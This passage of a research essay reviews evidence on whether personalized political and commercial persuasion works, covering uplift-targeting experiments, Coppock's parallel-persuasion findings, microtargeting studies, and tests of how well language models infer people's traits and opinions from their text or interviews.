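Knowing what would benefit a customer doesn't guarantee that recommending it will keep them, either. In an earlier field experiment, Ascarza (2016) and her co-authors studied a company that encouraged customers to switch to the pricing plan that would cost them least. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports that 10 percent of the customers who got this advice left within three months, compared with 6 percent of those who didn't, even though the advice may have been correct about their phone use.

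Another company had a policy of messaging customers whose retention score, a prediction of how likely they were to stay, fell below 0.391. *Segment Discovery* (2024) describes a randomized test in which these messages made almost no difference to customers with scores above 0.6 and tended to do more harm than good among those with low scores, the group the company was messaging. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025), which seems to cover the same experiment, suggests these customers may have found the messages intrusive. A policy based on the messages' estimated effects contacted only 6.47 percent of customers and kept more of them.

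*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) gives the most detailed comparison. It reports an experiment on reminders to community college students in New York City, who had to renew their application for federal financial aid, the FAFSA, every year. The experiment covered 25,167 students in 2017 and 40,638 in 2018. Randomly chosen students got extra emails and texts, with messages such as "you must renew your FAFSA each year." The reminders raised the share who filed by the June deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 points in 2018.

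Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the college system could have reminded only half of the students. Without reminders, about 36.5 percent of students would have filed on time. Reminding the half least likely to file would have raised the share to only about 38.5 percent, less than a third of the gain from reminding everyone. An administrator might choose these students because they seem to need the most help. Picking students at random would have achieved about half of the gain. Choosing the students with the largest estimated effects would have raised the share to 41.2 percent, about 68 percent of the gain.

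The students predicted to be least likely to file were indeed unlikely to file. But reminders work best on people who are already close to acting, and many of these students weren't. Some had dropped out of college by the time the reminders arrived, and reminders had less effect on them.

These experiments were about actions, such as cancelling a phone contract or filling in a form, rather than opinions, and the models used far less detail than a two-hour interview provides. The experiments show only that accurate predictions of what people will do can be a bad guide to whom a message will affect. They also concern whom to contact, whereas a persuader talking to Ana has to choose what to say.

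### Campaign professionals

*Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people who work in political persuasion can predict which messages will persuade. The researchers collected 172 messages on 21 issues, such as legalizing marijuana and cancelling student debt. They then ran a survey experiment with 23,167 people, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Some participants read messages about three issues and others read none, and everyone then gave their opinions on the issues. The researchers used the resulting 67,215 observations to estimate the effect of each message.

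They also asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the messages' effects. Ninety-one percent of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public expected larger effects than the practitioners did, and after allowing for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Long experience and expertise in the issue didn't make predictions more accurate either.

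The practitioners presumably knew more than most people about what voters think, but Broockman and colleagues did not test that. The study is therefore better evidence that effects are hard to predict than that people can know voters' opinions well and still predict effects badly. It also had fewer than 400 observations per message, so chance probably reduced the accuracy of the ranking that the forecasters were trying to guess.

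Forecasters did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages about face masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their forecasts were correlated with the real effects, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, though every group overestimated the effects. This test, with seven messages on one subject, was much smaller than the one with 172 messages on 21 subjects.

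Kalla advises campaigns to run experiments instead of trusting their instincts, and many already do. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran on a single testing platform in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Campaigns would have little reason to pay for these experiments if they could already tell from their polling which advertisements would work.

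### When an accurate prediction does help

The best counterargument also comes from the student experiment. Athey and colleagues found that a simple method that relied mostly on prediction did better than a more elaborate one that directly estimated the effect on each student.

The method starts from a student's odds of filing, which are the probability of filing divided by the probability of not filing. It assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds by the same number. In logarithms, multiplying becomes adding:

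log-odds of filing = a(x_i) + b × D_i

Here x_i is the information about student i, and D_i is 1 if the student gets a reminder and 0 otherwise. An ordinary predictive model, fit to data on students who got no reminder, estimates a(x_i). The effect of the reminder, b, is the same for every student and has to be estimated from the experiment.

The same change in odds shifts a probability more when it starts near 50 percent than when it starts near 0 or 100. If a reminder multiplies the odds by 1.35, a student with a 50 percent chance of filing rises to 57 percent, while a student with a 5 percent chance rises only to 6.6 percent and one with a 90 percent chance only to 92.4 percent. The method therefore gives priority to students whose chance of filing is near 50 percent. Reminding the half of students it picked would have achieved about 75 percent of the gain from reminding everyone, compared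 with 68 percent for the method that estimated effects directly.

This happened because filing was easy to predict, while differences in effects were modest and hard to estimate, even with thousands of students. The researchers could rely mostly on the predictive model to choose students, but they needed the experiment to learn how its predictions were related to the effects. Choosing the students most likely to file would also have worked well, but nobody could have been sure of this beforehand, and choosing those least likely to file would have seemed at least as sensible.

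A persuader can use the same shortcut if the goal is a yes or no decision, such as a referendum vote, and a message gives everyone a similar push. The prediction also has to reflect how close the person is to changing sides. Nickerson and Rogers warned that when a campaign's model gives someone a 50 percent chance of support, that person may be undecided or may have firm views that the model failed to detect. The undecided person may be easy to move and the other almost impossible. A rich user model has an advantage over a crude one here, because an interview might reveal that Ana has never given the policy much thought.

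The shortcut applies less clearly to opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone at 98 has almost no room to become more favorable, but someone at 10 has more room than someone at 50. A persuader who went only by room to move would concentrate on the firmest opponents, who may be the hardest people to persuade. The scores can't establish whether they are, because that depends on how people respond to persuasion.

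Even if causal knowledge must come from interventions, a language model can learn from interventions that other people carried out, and language models do predict many average effects well. But a persuader can be confident in those predictions only because researchers have checked them against randomized experiments, and high accuracy on survey answers would not have justified that confidence.

Even when a person's predicted opinion is a good guide to how easily they can be influenced, it may not help in choosing a message. In the log-odds model, each message would have its own value of b, and the message with the largest b would have the largest effect on everybody. The students near 50 percent are the most worth reminding, but the same reminder would work best for all students.

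## The case that most people are moved by the same things

If the same political argument works best for everyone, as with the student reminders, a persuader who knew everything about Ana would still send her the argument that works best on average. Some political scientists who run persuasion experiments think this is close to the truth. They believe people differ a great deal in their opinions but much less in which arguments persuade them.

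### Moving in parallel

Coppock, a political scientist at Yale, makes the fullest case in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). He argues that new information about a political issue moves nearly everyone's views in its direction by about the same amount, even if those views started far apart.

One of his examples is an experiment he ran with Emily Ekins and David Kirby. Some participants read a thousand-word newspaper column by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favor of a flat income tax of 14.5 percent. Coppock thinks the column lacked strong evidence for its claims. All participants then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. The researchers ran the experiment once with about 1,000 people from an online labor market and once with policy professionals, such as journalists, lawyers and Washington staffers. Among those who hadn't read the column, the average ratings of Democrats and Republicans differed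 by over a point in the online sample and by about 2.5 points among the professionals. The column moved both parties toward the flat tax in both samples, by between half a point and a full point.

Coppock accepts that effects can differ somewhat between groups. For example, a message might move Democrats by 3 percentage points and Republicans by 5. A large enough experiment would detect that difference, but he thinks it would rarely matter politically. It might matter to a campaign with a limited budget, which would gain two-thirds more from each Republican it reached. Coppock also makes the weaker claim that information rarely causes backlash, which means moving some people toward the message and others away from it. Backlash would make knowledge of individuals especially valuable, because the wrong message would do harm. None of the experiments in the book found any backlash. *Repeated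 Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of climate messages that surveyed 2,588 people in five waves, also found no backlash and no difference between the parties' responses.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives one reason to expect similar responses. Coppock discusses it as a possible account of what happens in people's minds, though he stresses that his experiments can't show whether it is right. In terms of odds, the rule is

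odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Suppose three people put the chance that a flat tax would help the economy at 20, 50 and 80 percent, and all of them read a report with a likelihood ratio of 1.22. Their estimates rise to about 23, 55 and 83 percent. All three move in the same direction by similar amounts, and they still disagree about as much as before. Their beliefs move together like this only if they agree on how strongly the report supports the belief. Coppock notes that someone who thinks NASA faked the moon landing could take footage of a rocket launch as further evidence that it was faked.

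The book is mostly about information, but people respond to other things too. Coppock imagines a progressive whose uncle argues for a border wall at Thanksgiving dinner. The conversation raises the listener's support for other border security from 20 to 25 out of 100, because the arguments are somewhat persuasive. It also lowers support for the wall itself from 2 to 1, because the listener now associates the wall even more strongly with bigotry. Coppock calls this second influence a group cue. Group cues can push different people in opposite directions, and a persuader can use them. Even if everyone responded to information in the same way, it could still help a persuader to know whose endorsement would attract Ana and whose would put her off.

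### Forty-nine advertisements

Campaign advertisements have small effects on average. This could be because large effects cancel out, or because the advertisements work only on the right audience at the right time. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested this during the 2016 American presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they recruited a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned participants to watch either one or two current campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidate on a five-point scale and said how they planned to vote. By Election Day, the team had tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. Because the experiments all used essentially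 the same methods, the team could compare audiences without also comparing different research methods.

On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points in the intended direction. It moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the closely contested states. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones.

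Some evidence suggested that the effects varied. Democrats' ratings moved by about 0.11 points after advertisements favoring the Democratic side and hardly at all after those favoring the Republican side, but Republicans showed no such pattern. The researchers also looked at each advertisement's effect on each party, separately for contested and other states. They estimated that the true effects on ratings had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across these combinations. A test rejected the hypothesis that the effects on ratings were all equal (p = 0.0002), but the same test on vote intentions found no clear evidence of differences.

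Coppock and colleagues call this variation small. It is small on a five-point scale but large compared with the average effect. If effects average about 0.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.15 and follow a bell curve, more than a third of the combinations have a negative effect, and some have an effect several times the average. Part of the variation is between advertisements, so the figure overstates how much audiences differ. Still, the experiments are better evidence that one more campaign advertisement has very little effect on anyone than that the same advertisement works best for everyone.

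### The most that personalization can add

Write e_i(m) for the individual effect of message m on person i. A persuader with no personal information can do no better than send everyone the message with the highest average effect. A persuader with perfect information would send each person the message with the largest effect on that person. The most that personalization can add is the difference between these two results:

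ceiling = average over people of [largest e_i(m)] − largest [average over people of e_i(m)]

The ceiling is never negative, because a persuader who knows everyone perfectly can still choose to send them all the same message. In the example of Ana and Ben, matching the argument to the person gives an average of 13.5 points and sending both the same argument gives 6.5, so the ceiling is 7 points. If the cost argument were better for both, the ceiling would be zero, even if Ana and Ben responded to it very differently.

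To see which differences between people matter, it helps to split the individual effect into parts:

e_i(m) = overall average + how persuadable i is + how strong m is + how well m suits i

If Ana is easy to persuade, every message has a larger effect on her, but this doesn't change which message is best for her. A strong message has a larger effect on everyone, and researchers can identify it with an ordinary experiment. The best message can differ from person to person only because some messages suit certain people better than others.

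Matching a message to its recipient may affect persuasion much less than general differences between people or between messages. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* reanalyses data from a study of advertisements matched to the viewer's personality. People differed hugely in how persuasive they found advertisements in general. The differences between advertisements were smaller, and matching an advertisement to the viewer's personality made much less difference still.

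An example shows how large the ceiling could be. Suppose a persuader has eight messages that are equally good on average, and each message's effect varies from person to person around that average, independently of the other messages, following a bell curve with standard deviation s. The largest of eight independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the ceiling is 1.42 × s. A real persuader has only a user model's predictions of these effects. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the true effects, then

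expected gain from personalization = 1.42 × r × s

This has the same form as the earlier formula for choosing among messages, but s now measures how much a message's effect differs between people, and r measures how well the user model predicts those differences. A model of only the average effects would provide no gain here, because all eight averages are the same.

| Effect variation (s, in points) | Accuracy of the predictions (r) | Gain (points) | Ceiling (points) |
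|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.28 | 4.26 |

A persuader who gains 0.43 points might have a fairly good model of people who hardly differ or a poor model of people who differ a lot. Measuring only the gain doesn't show which is true. If people hardly differ, a perfect model would raise the gain to only 1.4 points, but if they differ a lot, the gain would rise tenfold.

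*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to personal data. This may be because tailoring can add little to a message's persuasiveness, or because GPT-4 had a poor model of each person. This ambiguity weakens one of the main arguments for the view that people are moved by the same things.

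The example favors personalization by assuming that the effects of different messages on the same person are unrelated. If some people are easier to persuade in general, those effects will be correlated, and the maximum gain from personalization is multiplied by √(1 − c), where c is the correlation. A correlation of 0.75 would cut the maximum gain in half.

The example also assumes that all the messages are equally good on average. With two equally good messages and s equal to 1, perfect knowledge of individuals adds 0.56 points. It adds 0.20 points if one message is better by a point on average, and only 0.05 if it is better by 2 points, because the stronger message is then better for 92 percent of people.

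Some messages are more persuasive on average than others. In their archive of campaigns' own experiments, Hewitt and colleagues found that advertisements moved vote intentions by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in other races that year and 2.3 points in the 2018 races. The standard deviations of the advertisements' true effects were 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5 points. If these effects follow a bell curve, a campaign that could identify the best of eight advertisements would gain about 0.4, 0.7 and 2.1 points in the three groups of races over picking one at random, and it would need no information about individual voters.

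Stafford reports that Broockman, one of the researchers behind this archive, thinks campaigns have focused too much on personalizing messages and too little on testing them. That is sensible advice for a campaign that has to choose between the two. A persuader who can do both can start with the strongest messages and then try to match them to people.

### One trait or twenty

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tried to measure the gain from matching messages to people. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the study's two phases. In the first, the researchers tested many video advertisements for two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, on more than 23,000 participants, and used the results to train a model to choose an advertisement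 based on a person's traits. In the second, more than 5,000 participants each got basic information about the policy, a random advertisement, the advertisement that had done best overall, or the one the model chose for them.

Choosing advertisements by a single trait, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the single best advertisement. Using two, three or four traits did not increase this advantage. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment about a less common kind of campaign.

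An advantage of 70 percent is hard to reconcile with the idea that the same things move everyone. If the best single advertisement raised support by 3 points, targeting by one trait would raise it by about 5. But a persuader needs very little personal knowledge to get this advantage, since an American campaign usually has a good idea of which party a voter prefers. The finding that further traits added nothing is better evidence that detailed knowledge of individuals isn't very useful.

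It could also reflect a shortage of data. If researchers test 20 advertisements on 10,000 people and record four traits that each divide people into two groups, each advertisement gets 500 viewers, spread over 16 combinations of traits, or about 31 per combination. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average opinion of 31 people has a standard error of more than 5 points, which is as large as the usual effect of a message. Researchers can reduce this error with a statistical model in which the traits combine in simple ways, but they may then miss the complicated differences between people that a rich user model is supposed to capture.

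Targeting on more traits did seem to help in *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, a study of messages to encourage people to choose efficient light bulbs. It scored each strategy by the average energy intensity of the bulbs, where lower is better. With ten traits, a statistical model estimated that targeting would improve the score from 1.87, for the best uniform message, to 1.86. With twenty traits, it estimated an improvement from 1.88 to 1.84. An improvement of 0.01 can correspond to a fall of more than 0.5 percent in energy use.

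Targeting did worse in a test during the 2020 presidential campaign. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, trained an algorithm to choose among five advertisements attacking Joe Biden, each clearly aimed at a different audience. On average, the algorithm's choices did not do significantly better than random ones, although they did better in particular groups. Random choice is an easier standard to beat than showing everyone the best single advertisement.

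### Differences that group averages hide

Most of the evidence for parallel persuasion compares broad groups, such as Democrats and Republicans or young and old people. People within each group may still respond very differently. Suppose a message moves people by 5 points on average, individual effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, and party accounts for 5 percent of the variance in those effects. If the two parties are equally large, the average effect is 4.3 points in one and 5.7 points in the other. On a graph of average opinions, the parties would appear to move in parallel. Yet perfectly matching each person to the best of eight such messages would add more than 4 points, nearly doubling the average effect.

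Researchers have no direct way to measure this individual variation with an ordinary experiment. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide to research methods, mentions a test of whether individual effects vary at all. One clue is the spread of opinions. A message that moves everyone equally leaves the spread unchanged, so if the message changes the spread, its effects must vary. But an unchanged spread proves little. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points both with and without the message, then

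s² = 2 × 900 × (1 − c)

where c is now the correlation between the opinion each person would hold with the message and the one they would hold without it. If s is 1 point, this correlation is 0.9994, and if s is 3 points, it is 0.995. The difference matters a lot to a persuader, but no one can observe the correlation, let alone measure it to three decimal places.

Some studies report "individual treatment effects", but these can be predictions from a person's traits. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), for example, uses each participant's characteristics at the start of the study to predict how much they would consume with and without a nudge, then subtracts one prediction from the other. Two people with the same characteristics get essentially the same estimate, even if they would respond very differently.

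Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that they left out many traits that might matter, including personality, moral values and interest in politics, because they chose to run many short surveys instead of a few long ones. Coppock notes in his book that even where party predicts how strongly people respond, it may be only a marker for the real causes.

Another way to look for individual differences is to try to influence the same person many times. Kaptein and Eckles (2012), in *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion*, did this with book recommendations. In their first study, 179 students rated science fiction novels presented with sales pitches that appealed to consensus ("Over a million copies sold!"), authority or scarcity. Each student saw two books with each kind of pitch and two with a neutral message, so the researchers could estimate how each kind affected each student.

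The consensus pitches raised ratings on average, but their estimated effect was negative for 41.3 percent of the students. Estimates from so few books are very noisy, and Kaptein and Eckles expected this figure to be too high. By a stricter count, 23 students, or 12.8 percent, had effects significantly below zero. Some students responded well to consensus and badly to authority, so they differed in more than how easy they were to persuade. Differences of this kind make personalization worthwhile.

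Someone who disliked the two books with consensus pitches could be mistaken for someone who dislikes consensus pitches. Someone's mood that day could also affect their ratings. The second study, in which 70 students visited an online bookstore three times, about a week apart, and rated six books with each kind of pitch, makes both explanations less likely. The differences between students largely persisted from week to week. Because this study had no neutral message for comparison, it shows that students differed in which pitch worked better on them, but not whether any pitch backfired.

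Personality questionnaires explained only a small part of the variation, and adding age and gender did not account for the rest. In the formula, s was large, but a user model built from such facts would have had a low r. The students' reactions to earlier pitches revealed differences that the questionnaires did not capture.

It's unclear how far these results apply to politics. The samples were small groups of students, and it is probably easier to change someone's rating of an unfamiliar novel than their opinion on taxes. The method also works only if people respond consistently and one trial doesn't affect the next, as with Holland's light switch. Sales pitches for different books come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but repeated arguments about one policy don't. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by testing kinds of argument, such as appeals to cost and appeals to fairness,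 on the same people across many unrelated policies. If people's responses differed as consistently as they did in the bookstore, the maximum benefit of personalization could be large, and the actual gain would depend on how well a user model predicted those differences.

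## How much models know about a particular person

In the bookstore experiment, each student had to react to dozens of sales pitches before anyone could tell which kind worked on whom. A persuader could skip that step with a user model that predicted these differences from what a person has already said or written. The model would at least have to capture things that set Ana apart from other people. Researchers have measured how well language models do this, and the results depend heavily on what the model has to predict.

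### Age, income and other private facts

People often give away facts about themselves without stating them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly guessed from that comment that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual maneuver.

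The researchers gathered 520 Reddit profiles with comments from 2012 to early 2016 and had nine language models guess up to eight facts about each writer. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and worst on income (62.5 percent). After commercial anonymization software deleted place names and similar clues, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly about 55 percent of the time, down from about 86 percent.

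However, the researchers labeled the profiles by reading them rather than by asking the Reddit users, and the test included only the labels they felt at least quite certain about. The 85.5 percent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers about facts that a careful reader could find. Its accuracy would probably be lower on a random user, who may have revealed much less.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, checked a model's guesses about ChatGPT users against the users' own survey answers. The 1,057 users, in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, donated their complete chat histories. The researchers removed messages in which users openly stated things like their age or religion, then had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, guess from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of the model's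 guesses of a category that are right with the share of people in that category it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.86 on country, 0.76 on gender and 0.51 on age, which was split into four brackets. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to classify people who asked technical questions as male, and it labeled almost half of the women as men. It didn't correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Such a model gets a lot right about users who fit the stereotypes but gets others wrong, and wrong information could be worse for a persuader than none.

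For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had the model predict how each user voted in the 2024 general election. It scored 0.52 for votes, compared with 0.78 for education and 0.71 for religion. Google searches and YouTube histories were even less useful for predicting votes.

American party loyalties seem easier to detect. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave GPT-4o the posts of 3,511 Debate.org members who described themselves as Republicans or Democrats. It scored about 0.69 from posts on nonpolitical subjects and 0.75 from posts on politics, where random guessing would score 0.5. The scores were higher on Reddit, at 0.80 and 0.83, but the researchers had picked Reddit users whose comments were popular in a partisan forum. Such people are probably easier to classify than most.

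Personality is harder for models to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) had several models guess how people would answer a ten-item personality questionnaire. On whether a person "is reserved", the best model's guesses correlated at only 0.05 with people's own answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which also tested models on personality questionnaires, found that predictions often stayed close to how people in general score, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

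Knowing someone's age, income or even party is a long way from knowing their opinions. A person has one age, and traces of it turn up in all sorts of text. The same person has opinions on hundreds of subjects, many of which they have never written about. Demographic facts and party labels are also weak guides to any particular opinion. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and 70 percent of one party and 30 percent of the other favor a policy. Someone who knows a person's party for certain can predict that person's opinion correctly 70 percent of the time. If the party is itself a guess that is right 75 percent of the time, the accuracy falls to

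0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30 = 60 percent

A coin flip would be right half the time.

### Two hours of conversation

The models that predict opinions best have far more information about each person. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 American adults, then gave them the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as religion, race, family and government spending. Participants answered the same questions again two weeks later. The agreement between their two sets of answers, called retest consistency, shows how well a person's earlier answers predict the later ones.

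In the version of the study revised in November 2026, the simulated respondents run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which answers up to four survey questions at a time. The survey answers it gets about a person exclude the ones it has to predict. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the person's. The table gives the average accuracy on 150 questions. The baseline is always giving the sample's most common answer, which takes no knowledge of the person. The last column shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method closes.

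| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers (%) | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 | |
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3 | 0 |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 5 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 50 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8 | 67 |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5 | 100 |

The demographic description gave a person's age, gender, race, party and political ideology, and improved accuracy by only about one point. The gain wasn't small just because the model used the information badly. When the researchers trained a smaller open-weight model on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached only 62.2 percent accuracy with demographics, but 75.2 percent with interviews and surveys.

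The richest simulation closed about two thirds of the gap ((72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67). Its answers reflected something about each individual. In a check on 200 participants, they matched the real person's answers 73 percent of the time and those of a simulation with no personal information 64 percent of the time. The demographic simulation showed the opposite pattern, matching the person 61 percent of the time and the simulation with no personal information 75 percent.

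Retest consistency is a useful benchmark, but a model could in principle beat it, because people's earlier answers are partly random too. Suppose someone answers a question with "agree" 80 percent of the time and "disagree" otherwise. Two of their answers will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts "agree" will be right 80 percent of the time. So the richest simulation may have captured less than two thirds of what there is to know.

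Some of the questions were also easier to predict than they look. To predict a person's view of sex before marriage, the simulation could use that person's answer to the same question about young teenagers. After the researchers dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question, the interviews directly stated the answer to only about one in ten of the rest and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten more. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

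When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. This is useful to a persuader, who would rarely get two hours of someone's life story. But a deletion that large would often remove a single telling fact, such as the failure of Ana's father's business, so the small drop suggests that most of the accuracy comes from broad features of a person that show up throughout the conversation.

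The interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of what people do when money is at stake. The participants also played five economic games, including one where they decided how much of five dollars to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions were off by an average of 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using people's own earlier choices gave 0.21. The simulated players' choices tended to be closer than real people's to the ones that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when they have something to lose.

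Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### What 85 percent means

People often quote the study for the claim that its simulations were 85 percent accurate. The figure comes from the first version, in 2024, and it is a ratio:

normalized accuracy = accuracy of the simulation / retest consistency

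A score of 85 percent means that the simulations predicted people's answers 85 percent as well as the people's own earlier answers did, not that 85 percent of the predictions were right.

Dividing by retest consistency is sensible, because no one should expect a model to predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. But it makes the results look better than they are unless the reader also knows the score of a prediction made without personal information. With the averages from the new version, the interview simulation scores 69.4 / 79.5, or about 87 percent, and the simulation with interviews and surveys scores about 92 percent. Always giving the most common answer scores 75 percent, so a result of 85 percent is only 10 points above that baseline.

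The same problem affects Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that simulated respondents built from these answers were 71.7 percent accurate, or about 87.7 percent of participants' own consistency when retested. That is close to the result of the first interview study, even though it used no interviews. A later test on the same people gave a very different impression.

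### New questions for the same people

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each participant's earlier answers and had it answer the new studies' questions for that person.

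The team scored the predictions on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy measures how close a prediction is to the real answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833. The correlation between predictions and answers, calculated across people for each question separately, measures how well the predictions track which people give higher answers than others.

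| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy was 0.748, only slightly higher than the 0.734 it scored with no information about the person. Giving it hundreds of the person's answers in addition to 14 demographic facts made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. The extra answers did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for roughly 4 percent of the differences between people on a typical question. The simulated respondents' answers also varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

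The two scores can disagree because accuracy doesn't measure whether a model ranks people in the right order. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who have similar demographics and who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while a richer model might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, so the models are equally accurate, but only the richer one correctly ranks the second person as feeling less in control. A richer model can therefore capture some real differences between individuals even when it improves accuracy only slightly, and a persuader could use those differences to choose which of two people to approach.

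### Separating the person from the question

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found a way to measure that knowledge directly. They start from the average answer to a question, which they call the item mean. If the average support for a policy is 60 out of 100 and Ana's is 40, her answer deviates from the item mean by −20. (This is a deviation in her opinion, not in how strongly a message affects her.) Part of it reflects a lasting difference between Ana and other people, and part of it is chance, such as her mood or a misread question:

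answer = item mean + stable deviation + noise

Twin-2K-500 asked the same people some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, which makes it possible to estimate how much of people's deviations is stable. A stable deviation appears in both answers, so if the noise in the two answers is unrelated, the correlation between people's first and second deviations equals the stable share of the variance. The correlation was 0.612, so about 61 percent of the variance in deviations was stable, and the other 39 percent was noise that no model could predict.

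The researchers then divided the stable part in two. Some people give higher answers than others to almost everything, and this tendency made up 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 points were specific to the question. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and knowing that they are generally agreeable or hard to please would help little in predicting either.

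To see how well language models capture this, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from both the real answers and the predictions, then measured how much of the variance in the real deviations the predictions explained. They also compared each model's accuracy with an item-mean baseline, which predicts that each participant will give the other participants' average answer to that item. They ran both analyses on four sets of predictions, which they either took from earlier studies or generated with a released model.

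| Data | Variance in deviations explained (%) | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new studies by Peng and colleagues | 4.4 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| A survey on the 2016 American election | 10.8 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Experiments from a collection of 210 | 1.8 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The baseline, which treats everyone as the same person, scored higher in every comparison. On Twin-2K-500, which covers 2,058 people, it reached 92.6 percent of retest consistency, while the simulated respondents reached 89.0 percent. The simulated respondents' score is therefore weaker evidence of detailed knowledge about individuals than it had seemed.

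The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the baseline uses other people's answers to the question it predicts. A campaign could get those answers from a poll, but none exist for a question that nobody has asked before. The models also lost partly because they misjudged what people think on average. In the new studies, their average prediction for a question was 8.6 points away from the real average, on a scale from 0 to 100. This error would lower their accuracy even if they knew perfectly how each person differed from the rest.

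The second column of the table avoids both problems and is better evidence about personal knowledge. The predictions did contain some personal knowledge, because the explained variance dropped from 4.4 percent to almost nothing when the researchers matched each participant's predictions with a different participant in the new studies. But on Twin-2K-500, the model recovered only about a tenth of the stable, question-specific differences between people, while the participants' own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent. A persuader who wants to know what Ana thinks about a policy would learn much more by asking her once than by giving a model hundreds of her answers to other questions.

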